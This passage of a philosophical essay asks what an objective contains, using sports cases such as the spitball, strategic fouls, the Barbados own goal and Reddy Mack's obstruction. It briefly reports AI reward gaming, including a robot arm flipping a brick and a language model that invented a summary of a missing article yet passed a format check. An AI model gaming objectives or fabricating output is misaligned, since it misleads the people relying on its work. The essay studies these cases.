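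So "the rules contain everything" leads to opposite verdicts on the same move, depending on which rules we consult. García-Carpintero thinks that people can surely break the rules of online chess through a programming glitch. That seems right, but the natural reason is the program's purpose, since somebody wrote it so that people could play chess. The laws of chess do not mention the program, and the code would run the same way if its author had wanted to invent a new variant.

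The language model that made up a summary of a missing article was in a similar position. It failed to follow its instructions but passed the grading script's format check. The instructions and the script were both part of its specification, so one specification can contain two incompatible standards of success.

### Whose fault is a gap?

If the code contains all the rules, every surprising solution either breaks a stated rule or is good play. On this view, the arm that flipped the Lego brick was playing well, and calling its behaviour gaming is a scrub's complaint. Whoever wrote the reward is at fault.

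This view has some appeal because it puts responsibility on the people who can repair the reward. Popov and colleagues treated the flip as a mistake in their own design. Sirlin's ideal player, who knows only which moves lead to winning, is also more like a program trained purely on reward than like any human being. There is little point in accusing such a program of ignoring wishes it could not have learned about.

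But a reward can be faulty only if somebody wanted something that it failed to capture. If the objective of the Lego task was only to raise one face of a brick by three centimetres, the designers made no mistake and flipping the brick was a complete success. Anyone who blames the rule-maker for a gap therefore admits that the objective, as the rule-maker understood it, went beyond the rules.

Strict formalism also has trouble explaining how a game can be repaired. *Individuating games* (2020) uses the example of the rule that lets a pawn advance two squares on its first move, which players later added to chess. If a game is identical with its rules and goal, they replaced chess with another game rather than improving it. Likewise, engineers who correct a reward would be replacing one task with another, though they would say they were fixing the task they had all along.

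García-Carpintero answers that "game" can mean either one exact set of rules or a historical series of such sets that preserves the game's distinctive ways of overcoming obstacles. On this account, to tell whether a change is a repair, people need a view about which features of the game matter, and a list of its current rules does not rank those features.

### Gaylord Perry's spitball

The standard objection to the incompatibility thesis comes from baseball. The rules forbid the spitball, a pitch thrown after wetting the ball or smearing something on it, which makes its flight unpredictable. In 1981 Craig Lehman pointed out that many fans believed the pitcher Gaylord Perry threw spitballs. He argued that if the thesis were true, no game in which Perry threw one would count as baseball, and he thought nobody could seriously believe that (quoted in MacRae 2023, *Why the rules do not prohibit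 cheating in sports*). García-Carpintero adds that, under the thesis, Perry's teammates would not have been playing baseball in those games either. Rogers Hornsby, who like Perry is in the Hall of Fame, maintained that somebody had cheated in every one of the 2,259 major-league games he played in.

Lehman thought that Perry was still playing because he broke only one rule, and that a game ends when players break too many. MacRae thinks this misses the point, since a bank robber cannot defend himself by saying that most of what he did in the bank was legal. A defender of the thesis will also ask why one spitball does not end a game of baseball if one illegal move can end a game of chess.

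MacRae's own explanation borrows a distinction from law. An invalid will has no legal effect, while forging a will is a crime. MacRae compares illegal chess moves to the invalid will and most fouls in sport to the forgery. Sports test players against each other physically, and a slower player will sometimes grab a faster one. The rules prohibit this but also provide for it, with penalties meant to restore the advantage the victim lost. Referees miss some fouls, so cheats sometimes win. When people say that cheats never really win, they use "win" as a term of honour, as when someone says that a coward is not a man.

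Defenders of the thesis have two replies, and García-Carpintero rejects both. The first, from Kathleen Pearson, is that cheats have agreed to one activity and deliberately engage in another. But there is no reason to think that Perry wanted to do anything other than play baseball. The second, which García-Carpintero tentatively finds in Suits, is that an act is illegal only if the referee rules it so. That would make an undetected spitball legal and leave out games without referees. It would also mean that referees could never wrongly allow an illegal act, although sports keep introducing technology to help them avoid such errors.

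Treating code as the rules has the same defect as the referee proposal, because a program that always defines the rules can never misapply them. If the thesis fails for baseball, it is little help to anyone who sets objectives, because an agent that breaks a stated prohibition without being caught still gets its score. One can deny that the agent "really" succeeded, but only by a standard that is not part of the scoring.

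### Fouls with a price

Basketball coaches used to order their players to foul Shaquille O'Neal on purpose. O'Neal was poor at free throws, so giving him some could concede fewer points than letting his team's attack continue. In *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, Black (2026) distinguishes such strategic fouls from cheating on the grounds that cheats depend on hiding what they do from the referee, whereas players who foul strategically expect a penalty and have already taken it into account.

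Step 2 of the thesis, taken literally, implies that players who foul strategically have stopped playing basketball, although the rules of basketball determine what happens next. Wolf-Root replies that the rule against fouling is merely regulative. On his account, the constitutive rules are those that set the consequences of a foul, and the fouling player obeys them. Eric Moore likewise holds that formalism can count strategic fouls as part of the game, and that it leaves open whether they are morally wrong. Suits accommodated strategic fouls by putting rules with fixed penalties in a separate class. *Suits on Strategic Fouling* (2019) finds this defence partly unconvincing.

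Reiland's examples from boxing make it harder to treat the breakable rules as secondary. A boxer who kicks is no longer boxing, while one who lands a low blow gets a warning or loses a point and fights on. Yet the ban on low blows is as central to boxing as the ban on kicks, so we cannot tell from a rule's importance alone whether breaking it ends the game.

Even if this reply works, the rules leave open whether free throws punish a strategic foul or make it permissible. J. S. Russell compares a strategic foul to paying a toll to cross a bridge. Warren Fraleigh considers such fouls unacceptable when they interfere with the skills that the game is supposed to test. The two could agree on every word of the rulebook and still disagree about what the free throws are for. The basketball league eventually changed its regulations to make the tactic less effective, which is hard to understand if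 it had been content to let teams foul in exchange for the existing free throws.

MacRae points out that heavier penalties, the remedy Sigmund Loland has suggested, create new exploits. If a hockey team received a goal whenever an opponent committed certain fouls, its players would gain more from practising falling over to win foul calls than from practising shooting.

### Two minutes and fifty-nine seconds

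Sirlin explains the limits of writing better rules, which a formalist might still recommend after accepting all this. In shooting games, some players "camp" by staying in one place and waiting for opponents. A server can track everyone's position, so it could easily enforce a ban on staying in one zone for three minutes. But if camping is the best tactic, the best tactic will now be to camp for two minutes and fifty-nine seconds. A shorter limit would have the same problem, and a limit of a few seconds would also catch players who had only stopped to look around.

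Sirlin therefore wants organisers to ban only things that they can define completely, such as a particular card in Magic: The Gathering. This keeps the rules clear, but it prevents organisers from banning unwanted behaviour that shades gradually into acceptable behaviour. It also does not settle which cards they should ban. Sirlin's test is whether something dominates the game so much that removing it would leave a much better game. Applying that test requires some idea of what makes a game good, which the program does not contain.

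Sirlin himself reports the hardest case for his view. Super Street Fighter 2 Turbo has a secret character, Akuma, whom most other characters cannot beat. American tournaments banned Akuma almost without debate. Japanese tournaments have no such rule, but the top players there do not choose him. Many of them also avoid Old Sagat, who is not clearly the strongest of the remaining characters but beats half the cast with little effort. They think the game has more variety without him. Sirlin is not sure that avoiding Old Sagat is justified, though after ten years of tournaments he considers it just about reasonable. These players, who are among the best in the world at the game, are observing a limit that appears in neither the program nor the tournament rules.

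## The view that shared customs complete the rules

The Japanese players who avoid playing as Old Sagat are following the game's ethos, a term the philosopher Fred D'Agostino introduced in "The Ethos of Games" (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition of an ethos as a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how the rules apply in concrete circumstances. Conventionalism, which grew out of this idea, is the view that a game consists of its written rules together with its ethos.

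### Contact in a non-contact sport

Basketball is a non-contact sport according to its rules, but in practice players bump into each other all the time. Referees ignore much of this contact, especially when the bumped player's team can continue its attack. Sebastián Solanes and Páramo Valero (2015), in *Convencionalismo ético en deporte*, describe how D'Agostino used this against formalism. If playing basketball meant obeying its rules, hardly anyone on a normal court would be playing it, and formalists would be describing an ideal game that exists nowhere. Referees who let a bump go would be failing at their job, even though they provide the game that players and spectators expect.

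Stricter refereeing would not help. The philosopher Bogdan Ciomaga imagines a sport in which officials catch every violation and always impose a penalty that outweighs the offender's gain. García-Carpintero replies that such a reform would eliminate games like basketball.

D'Agostino therefore sorts acts into three groups. Permissible acts either comply with the rules or, like light contact in basketball, break them in a way that calls for no penalty under the ethos. The referee penalises acts that are forbidden but acceptable, and the offender plays on. Unacceptable acts disqualify a person as a player of the game.

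Shared customs give conventionalists a simple account of strategic fouls, which formalists had trouble fitting into the game. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a basketball team that is one point behind when its opponents gain the ball with twenty seconds left. The team fouls at once to stop the clock and hopes to score after the free throws. The rules forbid the foul, but it is acceptable because everyone expects it. On this view, whether free throws are a punishment or just the consequence of a legitimate tactic depends on how the basketball community treats them, and the answer may differ for other fouls and other sports. Footballers accept that a player may foul an attacker to prevent a goal, even if the player is sent off, but they do not accept a two-footed tackle that breaks an opponent's leg, though the referee shows a red card for both.

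*Pragmatic Conventionalism and Sport Normativity in the Face of Intractable Dilemmas* says that D'Agostino's account leaves room for a fourth group of acts, those that the rules permit but players find unacceptable. Its example is a football team that keeps attacking while an opponent lies seriously injured. No written rule requires players to kick the ball out so that the opponent can be treated, but they blame anyone who doesn't. Gaming an objective belongs in this group, because the agent satisfies the wording and people still object.

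| | Players accept it | Players condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow it | Ordinary play | Attacking while an opponent lies injured |
| The rules forbid it | Light contact or a late foul in basketball | A tackle that breaks a leg |

### Cheats who want to stay in the game

Oliver Leaman, also writing in 1981, went further and defended some cheating. In a passage quoted by MacRae, Leaman points out that cheats want to gain an advantage within the game, not to destroy it. His most controversial claim, as Morgan summarises it in *Competition and Fair Play*, is that clever cheating adds to the range of skills in a contest and makes it more exciting. Baseball's ethos includes something like this. Coaches teach young catchers to "frame the pitch", which means receiving the ball in a way that tempts the umpire to call a strike.

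MacRae answers that Leaman overlooks the officials. If a footballer throws the ball into the opposing goal, the match breaks down only if the referee lets the goal stand. On this account, enforcement keeps the game going, and cheating can be common without players approving of it. This also complicates D'Agostino's view, because someone who learned football only by watching matches could not easily tell the fouls players accept from the ones referees miss.

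### Three ways to spoil a match

In January 1994 Barbados played Grenada in a qualifying match for the Caribbean Cup. Barbados had to win by at least two goals to go through; otherwise Grenada would. The organisers wanted every match to have a winner, so a draw led to extra time, which ended as soon as either team scored. This "golden goal" counted as two.

Barbados led 2–0 until the 83rd minute, when Grenada scored. Barbados now had a few minutes to score again, against a team with every reason to defend. A draw would give them up to half an hour more, in which one goal would count as the two-goal win they needed. They also had little to lose, since at 2–1 they were going out anyway. So in the 87th minute a Barbados defender put the ball into his own net, making it 2–2. Grenada's players then realised that a goal at either end would send them through, since they would advance even if they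 lost 3–2. Barbados spent the last minutes of normal time guarding both goals, scored in extra time and won 4–2.

The organisers took no action against Barbados, whose players had broken no rule. Grenada's manager, James Clarkson, said he felt cheated and that a team is supposed to score against its opponents, not for them. But he also blamed whoever invented the golden-goal rule.

At the 2012 London Olympics, the organisers of the women's doubles in badminton replaced a straight knockout with a group stage, whose results determined the quarter-final matches. Four pairs, one from China, one from Indonesia and two from South Korea, had already qualified when they played their last group matches, and all of them seemed to want to lose. By losing, the Chinese pair, for example, could avoid their teammates until the final. Players served into the net and hit easy shots out while the crowd booed.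 The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs.

The pairs had kept to the laws of badminton, which cover matters such as serving and scoring. They had broken the federation's code of conduct, which required players to use their best efforts to win a match. That clause put a custom into writing, but people still had to judge what it covered. Nobody disqualifies runners who ease off in a heat to save strength for the final, though they too are not using their best efforts to win that race.

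In the 1981 cricket case, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball of a one-day match against Australia, so the batsman had to hit it over the boundary without a bounce. On his captain's orders, the Australian bowler Trevor Chappell rolled the ball along the ground, which made such a hit impossible. The laws allowed this at the time and the result stood. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, people universally condemned the delivery as against the spirit of the game, and New Zealand's prime minister called it "an act of true cowardice".

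Some formalists want to account for such customs within their own view. *Formalism Conventionalized* extends Suits's definition with David Lewis's account of coordinating conventions, which people follow because others do, such as driving on the right. It proposes that conventions pick out and adapt the rules a community plays by. This works well for basketball, whose players could be said to follow an adapted rule against serious contact, but less well for Chappell's delivery, because its critics agreed on which rule was in force and that he had kept it.

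### The spirit of cricket

Cricket's laws now refer to the game's ethos. In 2000 the Marylebone Cricket Club, which is responsible for the laws, added a preamble in which it asks people to play within the spirit of the game as well as its laws. The preamble makes the captains chiefly responsible for this. It gives examples of bad conduct, such as abusing an umpire, but does not define the spirit of the game.

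Players sometimes follow the custom to their own disadvantage. *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, an essay on cricket and the gaming of targets, describes how the Indian captain MS Dhoni let the English batsman Ian Bell go on batting after Bell was out under the laws. Players also disagree about what the custom requires. In 2023 the English batsman Jonny Bairstow stepped forward, thinking that play had stopped, and the Australian wicketkeeper Alex Carey threw the ball at the stumps and got him out. The players and umpires agreed that Bairstow was out, but the Australian captain thought Carey had acted within the spirit of cricket and the English captain disagreed.

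The essay defends leaving the spirit undefined. If someone turned it into precise laws, players would look for the most effective tactic those laws allowed, much as Sirlin's campers would wait two minutes and fifty-nine seconds. One reader objected that a clever optimizer would start predicting which tactics the cricketing public would condemn. Another replied that people who judge a tactic after seeing it are harder to exploit than people who must write every rule beforehand. This seems right, but players then have to guess at the limits, and a third reader observed that nobody teaches children football by withholding the rules and judging each kick afterwards.

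### What a newcomer has to learn

If conventionalists are right, an objective includes whatever limits competent members of the practice take for granted, even unwritten ones. An agent that knew only the wording and the scoring would be missing part of the objective. The language model that made up a summary of a missing article satisfied the grading script, but people who summarise documents for a living know without being told that they must not invent a summary.

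The agent would also have to work out which practice it had joined. The Philosophers' Magazine recounts a sportsman's remark that he would rather die than cheat at golf, but cheated sometimes at cricket and all the time at football. Golfers may expel a member for secretly moving the ball to a better spot, while footballers steal as many yards as they can at a throw-in.

One sport can have several codes. Amateurs in a casual football match often ignore the offside rule, which professionals take seriously. Borge uses a similar contrast to defend Diego Maradona, who scored a famous goal for Argentina with his hand. As Morgan reports the argument, elite players let the referee decide what is a foul, so Maradona had not agreed to report his own. In a park game without a referee, he would have had to disallow the goal.

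Some practices may have very little ethos to learn. In *Cheaters Never Prosper*, Hemmingsen (2020) considers games of pure chance that people play only for gain, such as roulette and slot machines. He rejects several proposals for an ethos that would govern how to interpret their rules, and concludes that cheating can be part of such a game if it deceives the judge. Conventionalists can find only the limits that participants share, and people who care only about the payout may share few.

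### Bad customs

Communities can also share customs that nobody ought to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics of conventionalism imagine a convention of never passing the ball to a black player. This would describe how a team plays, but it would give the players no good reason to keep doing so. A real dispute concerns North American ice hockey, where players fight to punish opponents who violate the sport's conventions, although the rules forbid fighting. Nicholas Dixon and other critics object that conventionalists must call this fighting justified as long as enough of the hockey community accepts it. According to Sebastián Solanes and Páramo Valero, Robert Simon compares conventionalism to the view that people should follow the dominant morality of their own culture, which leaves little room for reformers.

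A conventionalist could answer that an ethos determines only what counts as playing properly, and that people may have moral reasons to refuse to play that way. This is a good answer to the narrower question of gaming. A hockey player who starts a fight may be doing something wrong, but he is not exploiting a gap between what hockey players asked for and what they wanted. But the answer is also a significant concession, because an agent could then respect every implicit limit of an objective and still behave badly.

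William Morgan wants conventions to play a larger role than this, so he distinguishes deep ones from shallow ones. Baseball players run the bases in the same direction because they need to agree on one, and players at Wimbledon wear white by custom. *Pragmatic Conventionalism and Sport Normativity in the Face of Intractable Dilemmas* reports that Morgan considers such norms shallow because they bind people only as long as people find them agreeable. Deep conventions express what a community, at some point in its history, takes sport to be for. Amateurs who believed in playing for love of the game rejected professional coaches and strategic fouls, while professionals, who play for a living, tend to accept whatever improves their chances of winning.

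A community can therefore criticise its everyday customs by asking whether they fit its deeper ones. On Morgan's reading, D'Agostino could not say this, because he thought that a convention's authority came entirely from people's acceptance of it. But the same objection applies to Morgan's deeper conventions, since a community's idea of what sport is for may be bad too. Morgan also accepts that argument can settle a dispute only among people who share deep conventions, and that others must settle for a practical compromise. *Pragmatic Conventionalism* is more hopeful about such compromises and treats them as reasoned steps towards something better. That may be good advice for a sports federation, but standards still depend on the community. On Morgan's view, a strategic foul can be an abuse of the game among amateurs and good play among professionals.

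### When the format changes

The football and badminton cases reveal a different weakness. Before 1994, footballers almost never had a reason to score against themselves. They attacked the other goal because that was how to win, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they saw doing so as a duty. Badminton pairs in a straight knockout had no reason to lose, because a loss would have eliminated them. In each case the organisers changed the format, and what players had always done out of self-interest was no longer in their interest.

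Clarkson evidently thought that a custom already existed. But he was angry at the golden-goal rule, and nobody was punished, which suggests that the matter was not settled in football. The badminton federation could act firmly because its code already contained a clause about effort.

Communities often decide whether a tactic is acceptable only after someone has used it. *Optimized for Something other than Winning* explains that a new tactic in cricket starts a debate about the spirit of the game. Cricketers have accepted some tactics in this way and banned others, including the underarm delivery. A few are still disputed. For example, a bowler may run out a batter who leaves the crease too early at the bowler's end, but many players expect a warning first. These debates help later players, but not the first player who has to decide whether to use the tactic. To extend an old custom to the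 new case, that player would have to ask what the custom was for, and so appeal to a principle behind it.

### Customs of skill and customs of conduct

Conventionalism also seems to imply that AlphaGo's Move 37 went against the program's objective. The move was a shoulder hit where Go players are taught not to play one, and on this view an objective includes whatever competent players take for granted.

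The natural reply is that Go players' advice about shoulder hits is a custom of skill. Such customs describe what tends to win, as Suits's rules of skill do, and anyone who breaks one and wins has found an exception to it. Customs of conduct limit what people may do to win, so winning is no excuse for breaking them. Chappell's delivery achieved what his captain wanted, but people still condemned it. D'Agostino's definition of an ethos supports this reply, because an ethos concerns how to apply the rules, and the advice about shoulder hits is not about applying any rule of Go.

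One can tell which kind a custom is by asking why people follow it. Go teachers would say that a shoulder hit on the fifth line is weak, and a better player can refute that claim. Critics of the underarm delivery would say that it gave the batsman no chance, and its effectiveness only strengthens that complaint. People can apply this test before anyone has tried the tactic, but only if they know the reasons for the custom as well as the habit. A program that had learned only how often experts play each move would rate Move 37 and the underarm delivery as equally rare.

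The two kinds of reason can also be hard to separate. In the switch hit, a batter changes from a right-handed to a left-handed stance, or the reverse, while the bowler is running in. Cricketers argued about whether this was a brilliant new skill or an unfair way to upset a bowler who had placed the fielders for the original stance. In 2008 the Marylebone Cricket Club declared the stroke legal, partly because it is difficult to play and gives the bowler a good chance of getting the batter out.

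## The view that the point of the activity completes the rules

The Marylebone Cricket Club had no settled custom to follow when it ruled on the switch hit, so it considered skill and fairness instead. Interpretivists, or broad internalists, hold that such considerations are part of the game, along with its rules and customs. On this view, an objective would include the principles behind its rules, even if nobody has written them down or customarily follows them.

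### Turning each piece round three times

Wittgenstein, whom Suits set out to refute, remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a game "has not only rules but also a point". He was discussing the meaning of words and used chess as an example. Before a game, one player may hide a king in each fist and let the other pick a hand to decide who plays white. It would be odd to count this among the king's roles in chess. Wittgenstein then imagines a rule that players must turn each piece round three times before moving it. People who found this rule in a board game would be surprised and guess at its purpose, perhaps to keep players from moving too hastily.

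A strict formalist has no reason to be surprised by the rule about turning pieces, because it would be as much a part of the game as the rule about bishops. People guess at a purpose because they expect rules to serve one. Wittgenstein did not use this observation to judge unforeseen moves, but some philosophers of sport did, with a method they borrowed from law.

### The grandmaster's smile

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a chess tournament in which a player who "unreasonably" annoys an opponent forfeits the game. One player keeps smiling in a way that unnerves the other, as the grandmaster Mikhail Tal once smiled at Bobby Fischer. The rule does not define unreasonable annoyance, so the referee has to decide whether the smile counts.

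Dworkin denies that the referee may simply follow his own convictions. A referee who believes that clever people have too many advantages in life might want to allow the smile because it makes intelligence matter less. But chess is an intellectual game, so he must apply the rule in a way that protects the role of intellect. The harder question is whether chess is intellectual in the way poker is, where intimidating opponents is one of the skills, or in the way mathematics is, where it isn't. He could argue, for example, that bluffing belongs in poker but not in chess because poker players hide their cards, while chess players see the whole board.

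Lenta and Beck (2006), in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*, explain why Dworkin thinks the answer binds the players. By starting a game of chess, they tacitly consent to the enforcement of its rules and no others. When a rule is unclear, the referee asks what it is fair to suppose they consented to, and may study the whole enterprise to find out. Dworkin calls this asking about the game's character.

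Dworkin applies the same method to laws whose wording seems clear. His main example is the American case of Riggs v. Palmer (1889). Elmer stood to inherit under his grandfather's will and murdered his grandfather before the old man could change it. Under New York's statute, the person named in a valid will inherits, and all the judges agreed that this wording was unambiguous. A dissenting judge would have let Elmer inherit, so that people making wills could know in advance how courts would treat their wills. The majority refused, relying on a principle already present in American law that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

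Elmer had found an exploit, because he complied with the letter of the statute in a way that the legislature had probably never considered. In Dworkin's view, the court that stopped him was working out what the law had required all along, rather than making an exception to it.

### Reddy Mack at home plate

In 1999 J. S. Russell argued that umpires in sport should use this method, and Robert Simon supported his approach the following year. Nguyen (2017), in the survey *Philosophy of Games*, describes Simon's version as inference to the best explanation, in which one asks what values would best explain the explicit rules. In the survey's example, a professional golfer's clubs go missing on a flight, and a competitor has a spare set. No rule covers lending clubs. On Simon's approach, the competitor should lend the spare set, because golf's rules are best explained as supporting contests between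 worthy opponents.

Russell illustrates the view with an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. A runner scores by reaching home plate, and the catcher can put him out by touching him with the ball before he gets there. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he deliberately got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher long enough for two teammates to cross the plate. Mack argued that he had broken no rule. Under the National League's *The Rules of 1887*, which both major leagues had adopted, a "base runner" who obstructed a fielder was out. Mack had finished his run, so he was no longer a base runner.

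The umpire, Wesley Curry, called the next runner out anyway and disallowed the run after that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody overturned the decision, and it led to a new rule against such interference. A version of the rule is still in force. Russell argues that if Curry had followed the letter of the rules, other players would have copied Mack, and baseball could have turned into a "nine-inning-long wrestling match". Curry's ruling protected baseball as a test of running, batting, throwing and catching.

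Curry had more help from the rulebook than this story suggests. Another rule required members of the batting side to stay on their bench unless they were batting or running the bases. If Mack was no longer a base runner, as he claimed, he should have been on the bench, not at the plate. But the penalty for wilfully breaking a rule was to forfeit the whole game, and breaking the bench rule did not put a teammate out. Curry chose a milder remedy that gave Brooklyn roughly what Mack had taken from it. To do that, he still needed a view of what the rules were for.

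Russell's general principle is that umpires should interpret rules so that the excellences involved in achieving the lusory goal (winning by permitted means) are "maintained and fostered". These excellences are the abilities players need to overcome the obstacles the rules create. Lenta and Beck report that Russell thinks umpires may protect these abilities by resolving ambiguities, adding rules and sometimes even ignoring existing ones.

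### A chalk bag and a leap

Russell was writing about umpires, but his principle can serve as a procedure for judging any act that the rules did not foresee:

1. Name the skills that the game's obstacles test.
2. Ask whether the act displays those skills or bypasses the need for them.
3. Allow the act if it displays them, and treat it as forbidden if it bypasses them.

In a hypothetical contest, two climbers race up identical walls, and whoever triggers a pad at the top first wins. The rules forbid pulling on the safety rope or holding the edges of the wall. Halfway up, one climber unclips her chalk bag and throws it at the pad, which stops the clock. No rule specifies what has to hit the pad. But the bans on using the rope and the edges make sense only if the contest tests how fast people can climb the holds. Her throw bypassed half of the holds, so by the procedure she has not won.

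Suppose that her opponent leaps from the fourth hold to the seventh, skipping two that the route setters expected climbers to use. The organisers did not foresee this either, but the leap takes strength and timing on the wall, so it is good climbing. AlphaGo's Move 37 also passes, because it displayed the skill that Go tests. Trevor Chappell's underarm delivery fails, because it stopped the batsman from using his skill. Conventionalists could reach the same verdict on the delivery, but they needed a custom to appeal to, whereas the procedure can give an answer the first time somebody tries a tactic.

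This view also gives people a reason to reject bad customs. If ice hockey exists to test skating and control of the puck, then fighting does not belong in the game, however many players accept it.

Interpretivists can criticise rules in the same way. Nguyen reports the sport philosopher R. Scott Kretchmar's argument against games that end at a fixed time. A team that is slightly ahead often does best to stall until the clock runs out, which means fewer tests of skill. Kretchmar therefore thinks a race to a hundred points is a better game than a contest for the highest score in an hour. Basketball addressed the problem with the shot clock, which limits how long a team may hold the ball before shooting.

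Strict formalists had trouble explaining how a rule change could repair a game without replacing it. Interpretivists can say that a change is a repair if it makes the game a better test of the same skills. They can also explain why Grenada's manager was angry both with Barbados and with whoever invented the golden-goal rule. Deliberately scoring an own goal shows no skill at football, and the format had made it the best play available.

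### People disagree about the point

Suppose another climber, a metre below the top, lunges off the wall and slaps the pad as she falls. The lunge is excellent if the contest tests how fast someone can get to the top, but if it tests climbing with control, she fell before she finished. The ban on using the rope is consistent with both accounts, just as a ban on annoying one's opponent is consistent with both accounts of chess.

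Philosophers who accept the general approach disagree in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both Russell and Warren Fraleigh as broad internalists, but they take opposite sides on strategic fouls in basketball. William Morgan objects that interpretive principles are too vague to guide decisions and leave out the history of particular sports. Kretchmar thinks excellence is only one part of what makes sport valuable. If a sport also exists for play or companionship, a tactic could display great skill and still spoil the sport.

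Tao (2025), in *Revisiting broad internalism*, argues that Russell left the idea of excellence underdeveloped and that it should include moral virtues, which would help to settle disputes about applying rules. Including them would strengthen the case for lending the golf clubs. Otherwise, one could reply that getting one's equipment to the course is part of a professional's job. But people also disagree about what virtue requires, so a richer account of excellence might turn some disputes about rules into disputes about virtue without settling them.

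Russell answers that most observers who know a little about baseball can see the right solution to his hard cases, and that well-trained umpires will hold back where the solution is unclear. Lenta and Beck find this too optimistic, since an umpire can be wrong about whether a case is clear.

A more modest reply is that people can disagree about the point of a game and still agree about a particular act. No plausible account of climbing includes throwing a bag at the finish, so the judges can reject it without choosing among the accounts. They would have to choose in order to rule on the lunge, and in that case the organisers would do better to write a rule for the next contest. The procedure will therefore give no verdict on some unforeseen acts.

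### Games with little to interpret

Some games seem to have no point beyond their rules. Roulette tests no skill, so Russell's procedure fails at the first step. Dworkin's idea of a game's character is broader and may still apply. Roulette is a game of chance, and a gambler who used a hidden computer to predict where the ball would land would remove the chance. But Hemmingsen's work on such games suggests a limit to this reply. If the players care only about the payout, it is hard to say that chance is the point of playing rather than a feature of the machine they would gladly do without.

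A different difficulty is that the rules of a very simple game may not be enough to identify its point. Suppose two children agree that whoever touches lampposts the most times on the way home wins, and one stands still and taps the same lamppost two hundred times. Most adults would guess that the game was about running from one lamppost to the next, but they would be relying on what they know about children and other games, because the rule fits the tapping equally well.

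Rewards for trained agents vary in the same way. On its own, the Lego reward for raising a brick by three centimetres gives no reason to prefer lifting to flipping. But Popov and colleagues also rewarded the finished stack. The height reward makes most sense as a step towards stacking, so someone who studied all the rewards could infer that the arm was supposed to pick the brick up. The cleaning robot's proxy rewarded only a clean attic, so it offers no such clue about the other rooms. Where the rules contain too little evidence of their point, an interpreter has to look elsewhere, for instance to the person who set the task.

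### An umpire who knows that the batsman is out

Lenta and Beck give several reasons why people might follow the letter of the rules even when the point of the activity is clear. Players can predict decisions that follow the wording, and officials who apply it have fewer chances to make mistakes or show bias. Following the wording also leaves rule-making to the people entitled to do it. Lenta and Beck illustrate this last reason with an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which politicians cannot agree on how to reform Britain's electoral system and the queen settles the matter by decree. Even if she chose the best system, citizens could object that the decision was not hers to make.

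This objection has more force against overriding a rule than against filling a gap. Curry added a prohibition because no existing one fitted the case. In the "Pine Tar Incident" of 1983, the batter George Brett hit a home run with a bat that had sticky tar too far up the handle. The umpire called him out, as the rules required. Russell thinks this was unjust because Brett gained no advantage from the tar, and the league's president later restored the home run. Lenta and Beck observe that the rules were clear, so restoring the home run meant setting aside what the players had agreed to.

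An agent that games an objective usually exploits a gap, doing something that the wording allows. To count this as a failure, interpretivists need only be able to add limits to the rules. They can consistently hold that a climber may not throw her bag at the pad and also may not pull on the rope, even when pulling on it would gain her nothing.

Lenta and Beck's main example, a cricket case from the philosopher Colin Radford, shows that adding to the rules can also have drawbacks. A ball hits the batsman's leg, which stops it from hitting the stumps, and then flies to a fielder who catches it before it bounces. The batsman is out "caught" if the ball brushed the bat first, and out "leg before wicket" if it did not. The umpire is certain that one of these happened but cannot tell which. The laws require him to say how the batsman is out and to give the batsman the benefit of any doubt. Each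 way of being out is in doubt, so the batsman stays in even though the umpire is certain he is out.

A follower of Dworkin would say that the laws contain an unstated exception, which lets the umpire declare the batsman "out Caught-or-LBW". Lenta and Beck accept this as a possible solution but think it may depart too far from the rest of the laws, which contain no similar verdict. Legal positivists hold that a clear and valid rule remains law even when it is unjust. They could agree that the umpire should give the batsman out, but they would add that the umpire breaks the laws by doing so and may have to lie about what he saw. Lenta and Beck faxed cricket's governing body for England and Wales in January 2006 to suggest changing the laws.

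Dworkin and the positivists can agree about what the umpire should do and disagree only about whether he is still applying the laws. Their disagreement matters more when an agent games an objective, because it is then about whether the agent succeeded. On Dworkin's interpretivist view, an agent that uses an absurd loophole has not met the objective, because the objective excluded the loophole all along. Positivists would say that the agent has met a badly written objective, and that any complaint must rest on something outside that objective.

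### Scorer's discretion

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considers what a game would become if an official's power to interpret had no limit. He starts with a game in which the players keep the score themselves, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. Hart argues that the scoring rule has not changed and that the scorer has a duty to apply it. A final ruling can therefore still be wrong, and Hart rejects the conclusion that the score is now whatever the scorer says it is.

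Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the scorer decides as he likes. Players of an ordinary game can work out the score themselves and use it to guide their play, whereas in scorer's discretion they could only try to predict what the scorer will do. Players are still playing cricket if the scorer makes a few bad rulings, but not if he regularly disregards the scoring rule and they go along with it.

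Dworkin's referee can be wrong, so he is not playing scorer's discretion. If chess is more like mathematics than like poker, a referee who allows the smile has misjudged the game, whatever he sincerely believes. This answer is good but incomplete, because in practice players also need to be able to recognise a mistaken ruling. They can check a score against a scoring rule fairly easily, but a claim about the character of chess is much harder to check. Players are less able to hold a referee to the point of a game when that point is vague.

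The danger is greater when the interpreter is also a competitor. Curry had nothing to gain from his ruling, whereas Mack had a reason to prefer the reading on which he was no longer a base runner. A player who applies Russell's procedure to her own conduct acts as her own scorer. Her opponents lose nothing if she uses it only to rule out tactics the wording allows, but if she excuses herself from a written rule because she thinks breaking it this time would not harm the contest, she claims a power they never gave her. A climber who is unsure whether the lunge counts can ask the judges before the race.

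## The view that the designer's intention decides

According to the fourth view, an objective includes whatever its designer intended, even if the wording, the customs and the point of the activity leave that unclear. The child who proposed counting lampposts could have settled the matter by saying that the idea was to run from one to the next.

Most AI researchers define gaming in terms of the designer's intention. Dharna and colleagues, for example, call it an unintended way to obtain reward. These definitions are unclear to the extent that the idea of an intention is unclear.

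### A pain and a piano

This view starts from the idea that an objective is an instruction, and that an instruction means what the person giving it means by it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who is in pain while a piano is being tuned nearby, and who says "It'll soon stop." The words fit the pain and the tuning equally well, and no custom favours either, so what "it" refers to depends on which the speaker meant. Instructions can be ambiguous in the same way. If a manager asks an assistant to give a letter to Anna, and two people called Anna work in the office, the letter should go to the one the manager had in mind.

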